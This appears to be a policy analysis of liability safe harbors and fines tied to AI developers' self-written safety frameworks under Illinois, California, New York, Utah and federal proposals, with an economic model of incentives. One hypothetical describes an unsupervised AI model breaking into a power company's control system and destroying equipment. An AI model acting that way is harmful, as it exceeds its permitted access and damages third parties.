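# Legal safe harbors based on AI developers' own safety frameworks, and the incentive to write weak ones

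## Safety frameworks and legal safe harbors

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. A safe harbor is a legal rule that removes or reduces liability or penalties for anyone who meets stated conditions. Some American bills would protect a developer from lawsuits if it publishes a safety framework and follows it. Other laws fine a developer for breaking its own framework. In both cases, the developer writes the framework it has to follow.

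Suppose two developers have equally capable models. One promises in its framework not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have tried for two months to get past the safeguards and failed. The other promises to test for such abilities "where appropriate" and to apply whatever safeguards it judges suitable. Both keep their promises, which takes the strict developer months of work and the loose one a few days. Later, attackers use each model to kill several hundred people. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill usually called SB 3444, neither developer would be liable if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published and followed its own protocol, covered the bill's listed topics in that protocol, and published a report on the model.

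A safety framework is stricter if following it requires more costly precautions. A safe harbor based on developers' own frameworks gives the same protection to a developer that follows a strict framework as to one that follows a loose framework. The strict developer gets no extra protection for its months of testing, and it runs a greater risk of breaking one of its own commitments and losing the protection altogether. A developer that notices this has a reason to write a looser framework.

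### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks consist of a developer's promises to take certain steps before going further if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describes two thresholds applied in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Once a model reaches it, the developer evaluates it more closely and adds protections. The developer then applies the second, an acceptable deployment threshold, to judge whether the model with those protections is safe enough to release or train further.

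OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in the first area if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests models for this during development and before release. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before release, along with security controls. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development.

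OpenAI alone decides what safeguards its models need. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders, recommends safeguards for a model. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI has used these thresholds. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The resulting precautions can be burdensome. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

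Frameworks differ a good deal in what they promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions under which the company would halt development, and only seven state an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. METR counted whether an element appears, so a firm promise and a weak one on the same topic score alike, and the frameworks probably vary more in strictness than these counts show.

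Some of that spread comes from technical choices that are easy to overlook, such as the baseline a developer uses to measure its model's risk. It can pick a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021, or it can ask how much risk its model adds to a world that already contains its competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, while a moving one can let risk build up as each new model adds a little more. Two frameworks with near-identical thresholds can therefore lead to different decisions about the same model.

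### From voluntary documents to statutes

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September of that year, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework on December 18, 2023. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, keeps a copy under the title *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

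Governments then asked for more frameworks. At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, sixteen companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks and to define the level of risk they would treat as intolerable. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records that they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme cases. Four more companies joined later, but at the end of 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, still listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

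In September 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature called publishing a safety framework an industry best practice but said that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the law now binds a large developer to whatever it commits to in its California framework.

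Other governments adopted similar measures. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, became enforceable in August 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. (SB 3444, the liability bill in the opening example, is a separate measure. The state senate sent it back to a committee in May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).) Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three state laws as built on one template that has in effect become a national standard.

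The early frameworks were statements of intent, and the people who wrote them expected to change them as they learned. Courts and attorneys general now have reason to read such documents as legal standards. Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary, but both it and OpenAI (2026) have adjusted by addressing legal requirements in separate documents.

### Liability and how a safe harbor changes it

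If survivors of the attack in the opening example sued the developer, they would usually allege negligence, which is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same circumstances. A developer can be negligent without bad intent and without noticing the danger. Recklessness, which is worse and harder to prove, means knowing of a serious and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. A great deal of ordinary corporate carelessness is negligent but not reckless. SB 3444 would remove liability for that conduct for developers that qualify, because they would be liable only for reckless or intentional harm.

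Legislators can also offer weaker protections than immunity, such as an affirmative defense or a rebuttable presumption. An affirmative defense, if the defendant proves it, defeats or reduces a claim even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. A developer might admit that its model helped the attackers and still win by proving that it followed its framework. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw unless the other side produces enough evidence against it. If following a framework created a presumption of reasonable care, the survivors could still win, but they would first need evidence that the framework or the company's conduct fell short.

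Under preemption, the law of a higher level of government displaces a lower level's law on the same subject, so a federal statute can entirely override state rules or state-law claims. SB 53 preempts new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and does not apply where federal law preempts it.

One reason for a legislature to shield a company from liability to people it may have hurt is that a safe harbor tells the company in advance what care is expected of it. "Reasonable care" has little settled meaning for a technology this new, so without a safe harbor a developer learns what it should have done only after the disaster, from a judge or jury who know how things turned out. Legislators may also want to reward precaution, since a company that can reduce its legal exposure by being careful has a reason to spend money on care. They can also make disclosure a condition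 of protection, so that the public learns about tests and safeguards that the company might otherwise have kept to itself.

How well this bargain works depends a lot on who wrote the condition. An outside standard is written by someone other than the company that must meet it, and if the standard is demanding, the company has to be careful to earn the protection. A company meets an own-framework condition by following a document it wrote itself. The developer still gets certainty, and the public gets some information, though less if the document is vague. But this condition may not reward precaution, because the law protects the company for following its own text, which requires only as much precaution as the company chose to include.

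The term "safe harbor" has other uses. Davis Wright Tremaine applies it to a provision of Illinois's SB 315 that lets a developer comply by meeting a designated equivalent standard. Because that standard comes from outside the developer, the provision does not create the same incentive to write a weak framework. The term also refers to legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models for flaws.

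### Publishing, penalties and protection

A law can use a safety framework in three ways, and they affect a developer's incentives differently.

A duty to publish requires the developer to have a safety framework and make it public. On its own, this duty may slightly favor stricter frameworks, because journalists, customers and employees can compare them across companies. A penalty for breaking the framework means the developer can be fined for promises it doesn't keep. SB 53 contains both the duty and the penalty, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Protection for following the framework, as in SB 3444, lets the developer use the same document as a defense against victims' claims.

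SB 53's fine and protection of the SB 3444 type both make a loose framework more attractive, because a framework that promises less is easier to follow. A $1 million fine is small for a company covered by California's framework rules, which apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas liability for a disaster with hundreds of victims could run to billions. SB 53 also leaves every other legal duty in place, so a California developer that follows a weak framework avoids the fine but can still face a negligence suit. Protection of the SB 3444 type would defeat that suit. The incentive to write a weak framework should therefore be stronger under such a protection than under a modest fine, at least for developers that take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

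### Why legislators let companies write the rules

The usual alternative is for a legislature or agency to write the safety standard itself, as governments do for aircraft and drugs. The argument against doing this for frontier models is that most of the people who know how to test them work for the companies that build them, and that their knowledge quickly goes out of date. California's legislature gave both reasons in the findings of SB 53, citing the need to "leverage industry expertise" and a frontier that is "rapidly evolving".

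There is good evidence for both points. Nuclear engineers can often estimate the risk of an accident from records of how often parts have failed. The Frontier Model Forum observes that AI developers have no such history, and that even their numerical estimates often come from asking experts. A regulator would therefore have little data for setting an acceptable failure rate. Anthropic also revises its framework often. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic writes there that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. A statute that did specify them would probably have been wrong within a year, and legislatures are slow to amend statutes.

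OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is perhaps the clearest case. In April 2025 the company had not worked out what safeguards a model at that level would need, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to the threshold. A legislature drafting in 2025 could hardly have filled a gap that OpenAI's own specialists had left open. But a company that fills the gap that late is in an awkward position, because it must decide how much safety is enough when it already has a powerful model it wants to release.

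Developers' expertise is a reason to let them write their own safety frameworks, but a much weaker reason to let those frameworks determine whether their precautions were adequate. A legislature could leave that second decision to a court, an agency or an auditor. Anthropic takes a similar view. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and suggests it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

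## How a law attaches protection or penalties to a developer's own framework

SB 3444, the Illinois liability bill, would have let a developer choose its own precautions and, unless it was reckless, decide whether they were adequate. California's SB 53 also relies on the developer's own safety framework but attaches fines to it instead of immunity. The two texts share much of their vocabulary and differ mostly in a few short clauses.

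### Which harms SB 3444 covers

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly on February 4, 2026. The bill protects any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, defined as one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing.

The protection applies only to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or the destruction of property worth $1 billion or more. A frontier model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either because someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Some large disasters fall outside this definition. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack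 on a bank, the attack involves meaningful human intervention and none of the listed weapons, so the bank could still sue the developer for negligence.

Because of the size threshold, a developer whose model caused $900 million of damage would face an ordinary negligence suit, but it could claim immunity if the damage reached $1 billion. A company would understandably want protection from the largest claims, since they could bankrupt it, but those claims also give it the most reason to be careful.

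### What the developer has to publish

To qualify for immunity, a developer must publish and follow a protocol and publish a transparency report on the model. A developer that publishes nothing does not violate the bill, but it does not get the immunity.

The protocol must include a "high-level summary" of seven topics:

- the tests the developer uses to assess the risk of foreseeable critical harms
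- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model poses a critical risk, how it judges whether a model has reached one, and an illustration of what it may do in that case
- its safeguards, and how it assesses whether they work
- whether and how it uses third parties to assess risks, capabilities or safeguards
- its cybersecurity, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering
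- how it will monitor models it has released for critical harm, and how it would respond
- how it decides that a model presents new risks that call for further assessment

The bill sets no level of safety for any of these. A developer has to describe its tests, but they can be easy tests. It has to state thresholds, but it can set them so high that no model will reach them for years. A developer that never uses outside testers can satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it never uses them. The transparency report must summarize the results of the developer's assessments, and the results can be bad. (A developer that published alarming results and released the model anyway would, admittedly, be handing plaintiffs good evidence of recklessness.)

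The developer may also redact either document as necessary to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information". It doesn't have to explain a redaction or keep the full version, so an outsider may be unable to tell what the developer promised or whether it kept the promise.

The bill requires a developer to adhere to its protocol only "prior to the release of the frontier model", but monitoring, one of the protocol's topics, mostly happens after release. Read literally, the bill would let a developer promise continuous monitoring, stop it soon after release, and keep its immunity.

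### Exemptions and deemed compliance

A developer does not need a protocol or a report for a model if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks of critical harm between that model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This is sensible because developers release many small updates, and a full report on each would be wasteful. But the developer makes the initial judgment, and a developer that has barely tested its new model may have little reason to foresee a difference. The word "reasonably" would let a court disagree with the developer's judgment, but only after the harm had occurred.

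The bill also contains deemed-compliance clauses, which treat a company as meeting one law's requirements because it has done something else. A developer that has produced a broadly similar protocol would qualify for the immunity if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements of the EU's Code of Practice. It would also qualify if it signed an agreement letting a federal agency examine its models, evaluate their risks, and release information about the evaluations of public models. As worded, the bill doesn't require a developer using either route to have followed the protocol it produced.

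Under the European requirements, Kodama and Chen explain, a developer that signs the Code must normally bring in independent evaluators for each new model, and must at a minimum secure its models against insiders and outside attackers other than states. SB 3444 would have used an outside standard, at least in part, if it had made immunity depend on meeting these requirements, but a developer only has to agree to them. European regulators could penalize a developer that signed and then did little, but that developer would apparently still be immune in Illinois. The federal route has a similar gap, because the agreement must let the agency test the model but doesn't require the model to do well. A developer using this route would certify to the state attorney general that it has such an agreement. A false certification would violate the Act, but the bill states no penalty for it.

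A further clause treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework for frontier models. California's SB 53 would be the obvious candidate. California grants no immunity to developers that obey SB 53, so following that law could have given a developer a protection in Illinois that it did not have in California.

### One accident under SB 3444

Suppose a developer releases a model that businesses use to run software unattended. The developer writes in its protocol that it tests for autonomous hacking with tasks lasting up to an hour, and that it may restrict access to a model that scores above a certain level. The model scores below that level, and the developer publishes its protocol and report. By then, most other developers use tasks lasting several days, because models have started to succeed at longer attacks. Four months later, a copy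 of the model working for a customer breaks into an electricity company's control system and wrecks $1.5 billion of equipment.

This is a critical harm because the damage exceeds $1 billion, nobody was supervising the model, and the break-in would be a crime if a person had done it. The developer was careless to rely on short tests, but nobody there knew the model could do this, so a court would probably not find recklessness. The protocol covers the seven topics, and the developer followed it before release. The electricity company therefore recovers nothing from the developer, although it could still sue the customer, whom the bill does not protect.

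Now suppose the developer had promised ten days of tests, and a manager stopped them after nine to meet a launch date. The developer did not adhere to its protocol, and the bill makes no exception for breaches that were small or had no effect on the outcome, so the developer loses its immunity and faces a $1.5 billion claim. It might well win, because nine days of testing is good evidence of reasonable care, but it would have to defend itself in court, while the company that tested for an hour would not. A lawyer would probably suggest leaving the number of days out of the next version of the protocol.

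### How the bill lost its main supporter

In April 2026, OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Law professors told Munis that the recklessness threshold was far too lenient, and experts told her the bill was unlikely to pass.

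OpenAI backed away from the safe harbor in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, a report in an AI policy newsletter, quotes written testimony to the Illinois Senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

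This explanation is only partly convincing. OpenAI had an interest in aligning the rules, and the bill's European and federal routes match what the company had asked California for in 2025. But the safe harbor was central to SB 3444. The bill's publication duties exist only as conditions of immunity, so without the immunity almost nothing would be left to support. Transformer also notes that the bill's sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

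The Senate gave the bill four successive committee deadlines. It sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on May 22, the day the last deadline expired, according to the legislative history in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). That history lists no vote on the bill. Anthropic had backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which became SB 315. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI also endorsed SB 315 before the legislature passed it in May.

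### Fines for breaking a framework under SB 53

The central clause of California's law, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Unlike the protocol in SB 3444, this framework is compulsory.

SB 53 lists ten topics and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. Most have a counterpart in the Illinois bill, but California adds several, including how the developer draws on national and international standards, how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only inside the company. Like the Illinois bill, SB 53 doesn't require any level of safety, so a developer can comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

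Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which can reach $1 million depending on the severity of the violation. A developer can be fined for violating its own framework, failing to publish or submit a required document, failing to report a serious safety incident, or making certain false or misleading statements.

The rules on statements cover more than the framework itself. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. These rules make it harder for a developer to publish a strict framework for show and then ignore it. They might also encourage vagueness, because a general statement is much less likely to be wrong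 than a specific one.

California's law requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not forbid changes that weaken the framework, and the attorney general cannot reject a poor justification. But a developer that drops a commitment must do so publicly and give a reason, which SB 3444 did not require. California's law is also stricter about redactions. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and must keep the full text for five years.

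Nobody routinely checks whether a developer follows its framework. The attorney general's most likely source of information about a breach is probably an employee. Kodama and Chen point out that California bars employers from retaliating against any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of SB 53, including a breach of the company's published safety policy. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

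The power station accident would have different legal consequences in California. The developer that promised one-hour tests and ran them would owe no fine for breaking its framework, while the developer that stopped on day nine could owe up to $1 million. But the electricity company could sue either developer for negligence, because SB 53 does not limit remedies under other laws. In that suit, the nine days of testing would count in the second developer's favor.

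### OpenAI's proposal to California

SB 53 might have included a broader deemed-compliance clause. OpenAI's chief of global affairs asked Governor Gavin Newsom for one in a letter dated August 11, 2025, seven weeks before Newsom signed the law. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it signed a parallel regime such as the EU's Code or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and had committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

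Lehane's best argument was that some tests require classified information and national security expertise, which federal agencies have and a state generally lacks. If California wants its residents to benefit from these tests, it could reward developers for taking part in them. He also argued that duplicate rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them.

The pseudonymous critic nomadsvagabonds replied in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the letter confused harmonization with substitution. Governments harmonize their laws by agreeing on definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork, but each can still enforce its own law. Substitution cancels a state's requirements for developers that follow another regime. The critic added that federal testing agreements were voluntary, focused on national security, and did not have to produce public results, and that the European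 Code required less public disclosure than SB 53.

The objection about disclosure seems right to the extent that California aimed to inform the public. The comparison is less one-sided on safety, because the Code specifies some precautions that SB 53 leaves entirely to the developer. A clause that accepted actual compliance with the Code might even have made developers more careful. But under Lehane's wording, signing the Code would be enough, and the European route in SB 3444 has the same weakness.

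The California Legislature accepted a much narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules on incident reporting that are equivalent to or stricter than California's, and a developer can then follow the federal rules instead. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also violates California's law. The clause does not apply to the duty to publish a framework or to comply with it.

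OpenAI later came to support SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company publicly backed the law as part of its efforts to raise safety and security standards across the industry. One expert suggested that its position could also hinder competitors.

### How New York differs

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to a safety standard. The version the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from deploying models that posed risks of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. A developer could not have satisfied that rule just by following a weak framework. On March 27, 2026, the governor signed an amendment negotiated with legislators, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the earlier version and does not contain the prohibition.

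The remaining provisions are close to SB 53, with the same ten topics and the same rules on revisions, redactions and misleading statements. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. This wording may give New York's attorney general a better case against a vague framework, though no court has yet said how much detail is enough. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The Act does not give victims a right to sue over violations, but it does not affect their rights under other laws.

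The Act also creates a developer-funded office within the Department of Financial Services and gives it power to write rules. The Act lists further reporting and publication requirements as examples of what the office may consider. The office could presumably use this power to require more complete frameworks, but it is much less clear whether it could require safer ones.

### Utah's chatbot law

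The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, also protects companies for following documents they write themselves, but sets stricter requirements for their contents. The law regulates chatbots that offer something like therapy. A company that supplies one gets an affirmative defense if it writes a policy, files it with the state's Division of Professional Licensing, and proves that it complied with every requirement of the policy at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of how it built the chatbot, including the underlying models and training data.

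The policy must describe fifteen sets of procedures. Some are as open-ended as the topics in SB 3444, but others are more specific. Licensed therapists must take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot. The supplier must test it before launch and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. A court can use this comparison to judge the policy against an outside standard. A supplier that promised only to test "where appropriate" would have trouble showing that its policy qualified.

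Utah could do this partly because therapy is an old profession with licenses, clinical guidelines and research on outcomes. There is no equivalent profession whose ordinary risk could serve as the benchmark for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Even in Utah, the supplier runs the tests, internal audits are enough, and the law doesn't require the Division to approve a policy before the supplier relies on it.

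The defense also applies only to proceedings under two provisions of Utah's professional licensing law, which cover unlawful conduct, such as practicing without a license, and unprofessional conduct. It would not protect a supplier from a negligence suit by a harmed user's family, or from a fine for breaking the privacy and disclosure rules elsewhere in HB 452. A supplier that games its policy therefore gains far less than a frontier developer could have gained under SB 3444.

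### The federal RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in June 2025. The bill would make AI developers immune from civil liability, including under state law, when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. Developers who acted recklessly or with willful misconduct would not be immune.

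To qualify, the developer must publish two documents and keep them current. A model card describes the product's training data, tests, limitations and safeguards. A model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the hidden text the model receives before a user's question. The developer must also tell professionals about known limitations and ways the product fails. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

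The bill rewards disclosure and does not make immunity depend on keeping promises about future precautions. A developer therefore has less reason to promise little, but it could sell a product with serious flaws and still be immune if it described them. Lummis argues that the professional can then decide whether to rely on the product. "This legislation doesn't create blanket immunity for AI," she said in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), adding that professionals remain responsible for the advice they give. Her argument has some force for a doctor who can check a diagnosis, but it would have very little for the electricity company, which never chose the model and had no chance to check its work.

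The model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", but the bill doesn't say whether this means the most rigorous peer or the typical one. Under the first reading, one careful company could raise the requirement for everyone, while under the second, companies could all publish thinner cards and remain eligible.

The RISE Act is more forgiving of small failures than SB 3444. A developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. A similar causation rule in SB 3444 might have protected the developer that stopped its tests on day nine, if a tenth day of testing would have found nothing. The rule would have made ambitious promises less risky for developers, but they would still have had no reward for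 making them. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, listed the bill as still in committee.

The table compares these laws and proposals by what a company must do, who writes the document, what the company gains, and who checks.

| Law or proposal | Condition | Author of the document | Benefit of compliance | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Publish a protocol on seven topics, adhere to it before release, publish a report | The developer | Immunity for critical harm, unless reckless or intentional | None before a lawsuit |
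| SB 3444, deemed compliance | Produce a protocol and either agree to the EU's requirements or sign a federal testing agreement; or comply with a similar state law | The developer, plus the EU, a federal agency or another state | The same immunity | None for the immunity itself; outside regulators enforce only their own rules |
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it | The developer | No fine (up to $1 million per violation); lawsuits remain possible | Attorney general |
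| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, but "in detail" | The developer | No fine (up to $1 million, then $3 million); lawsuits remain possible | Attorney general and a new state office |
| Utah HB 452 | File a policy with fifteen required sets of procedures and comply with all of it | The supplier, within the legislature's list | Affirmative defense in certain licensing and conduct cases | The state receives the policy; a court or agency judges the defense |
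| Federal RISE Act (not enacted) | Publish and update a model card and specification; inform professionals of limitations | The developer, with industry peers as a yardstick | Immunity for errors in professional use, unless reckless or willful | A court, if a client sues |
| OpenAI's 2025 proposal to California | Sign the EU's Code or a federal safety agreement | The EU, or the agency and the developer together | Treatment as compliant with California's requirements | European regulators or the federal agency |

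## How strict a framework is it worth writing?

SB 3444 would have given a developer immunity for following its framework, while SB 53 only fines it for breaking one. A small economic model helps compare how much precaution such rules encourage. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not estimate the risk from any real AI system.

Let s be the strictness of a developer's framework, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for precautions that remove all risk. Assume for now that the developer follows its framework exactly. Following it costs 100s², and the expected harm from disasters is 100(1 − s), both in millions of dollars. Expected harm is the size of a disaster multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster counts as $100 million.

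The cost rises with the square of s because a developer starts with the cheapest precautions. Raising s from 0.20 to 0.21 costs about $0.4 million, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 costs about $1 million. Either step prevents $1 million of expected harm.

### Liability without a safe harbor

A developer that had to pay for all the harm would keep adding precautions until the next step cost more than the harm it prevented. It would stop at s = 0.5, where precautions cost $25 million and the remaining expected harm is $50 million. The total of $75 million is the lowest possible at any level of strictness, so 0.5 is also the best choice for society.

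Real developers would usually expect to pay for less than that. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the probability that victims sue, h is the harm, and y is the company's assets. If the harm is larger than the assets, the company can pay only what it has. A developer with $5 billion that faces an 80% chance of a suit after a $10 billion disaster therefore expects to pay $4 billion, or 40% of the harm. Difficulty in proving which AI system caused a disaster would lower the share further.

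At 40%, each step of 0.01 saves the developer only $0.4 million, so it stops at s = 0.2. It spends $4 million on precautions and expects to pay $32 million in damages, for a total of $36 million. Expected harm is $80 million, and the cost to society is $84 million.

### What immunity changes

Suppose this developer now gets full immunity if it follows its own framework, and the statute's minimum requirements amount to a strictness of 0.05. A list of topics with no required level of safety, as in SB 3444, might be about that strict. The developer chooses 0.05, because any precaution above the minimum costs it money and saves it nothing. Its own costs fall from $36 million to $0.25 million, and the cost to society rises to $95.25 million.

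If the legislature instead offers the same immunity for meeting an outside standard of 0.5, the developer has to spend $25 million to qualify. This is less than the $36 million it would face without the safe harbor, so it accepts the offer, and the cost to society falls to $75 million.

| Rule | Strictness chosen | Developer's expected cost ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) | Total cost to society ($ million) |
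|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Developer pays for 40% of harm | 0.2 | 36 | 80 | 84 |
| Immunity for following its own framework, minimum 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 95 | 95.25 |
| Immunity for meeting an outside standard of 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The same legal reward can therefore lower strictness from 0.2 to 0.05 or raise it to 0.5, depending on who sets the standard.

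An outside standard can help without being exactly right. The developer would accept any standard below 0.6, where precautions cost $36 million, and any standard between 0.2 and 0.6 is better for society than liability alone. A standard below 0.2 would be worse than no safe harbor, because the developer would cut its precautions to match. If the legislature asked for 0.7, the developer would turn down the immunity and stay at 0.2. Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) describes a related result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser for compulsory standards: tightening a standard improves the firms that comply but leads others to break it and risk the penalty.

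Victims fare worse under this arrangement than the total suggests. If they bear whatever the developer doesn't pay, their expected loss is $48 million under partial liability and $50 million under the outside standard, where fewer disasters happen but nobody compensates them. Society gains mostly because the developer gets a better deal and has to take more care in return.

The developer will also spend no more on precautions than the immunity is worth to it. Suppose a developer expects to pay for only 10% of the harm, perhaps because a likely disaster would cost many times its assets. It would choose 0.05 even without a safe harbor, so immunity for following its own framework would make no difference. It would also refuse any outside standard above about 0.31. Supporters of a safe harbor could fairly say that giving up liability for the very largest disasters loses little, but by the same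 reasoning a legislature has little to offer in exchange for strict precautions against them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a bargain based on an outside standard. It would protect developers who join a private governance scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, and it describes a full safe harbor as ideal for getting developers to participate.

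### Minimum standards and liability together

A low statutory minimum would do no damage if liability stayed in place. In the example, the developer facing 40% of the harm would choose 0.2 whether or not the law required 0.05.

Shavell's theory explains why a legislature might combine a low minimum standard with liability. A regulator usually can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. Liability lets each company use what it knows about its own risks, but a company has less incentive to be careful if it couldn't pay the full damages or might never be sued. When both apply, a company takes the level of care the regulator requires or the level liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability.

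Shavell considers companies that might cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only control, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies also face liability, have $80,000 in assets and have a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70. This lower standard affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability leads the others to spend more than $70. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, liability is too weak to make any company spend more than the standard requires, and the best standard returns to $86.12.

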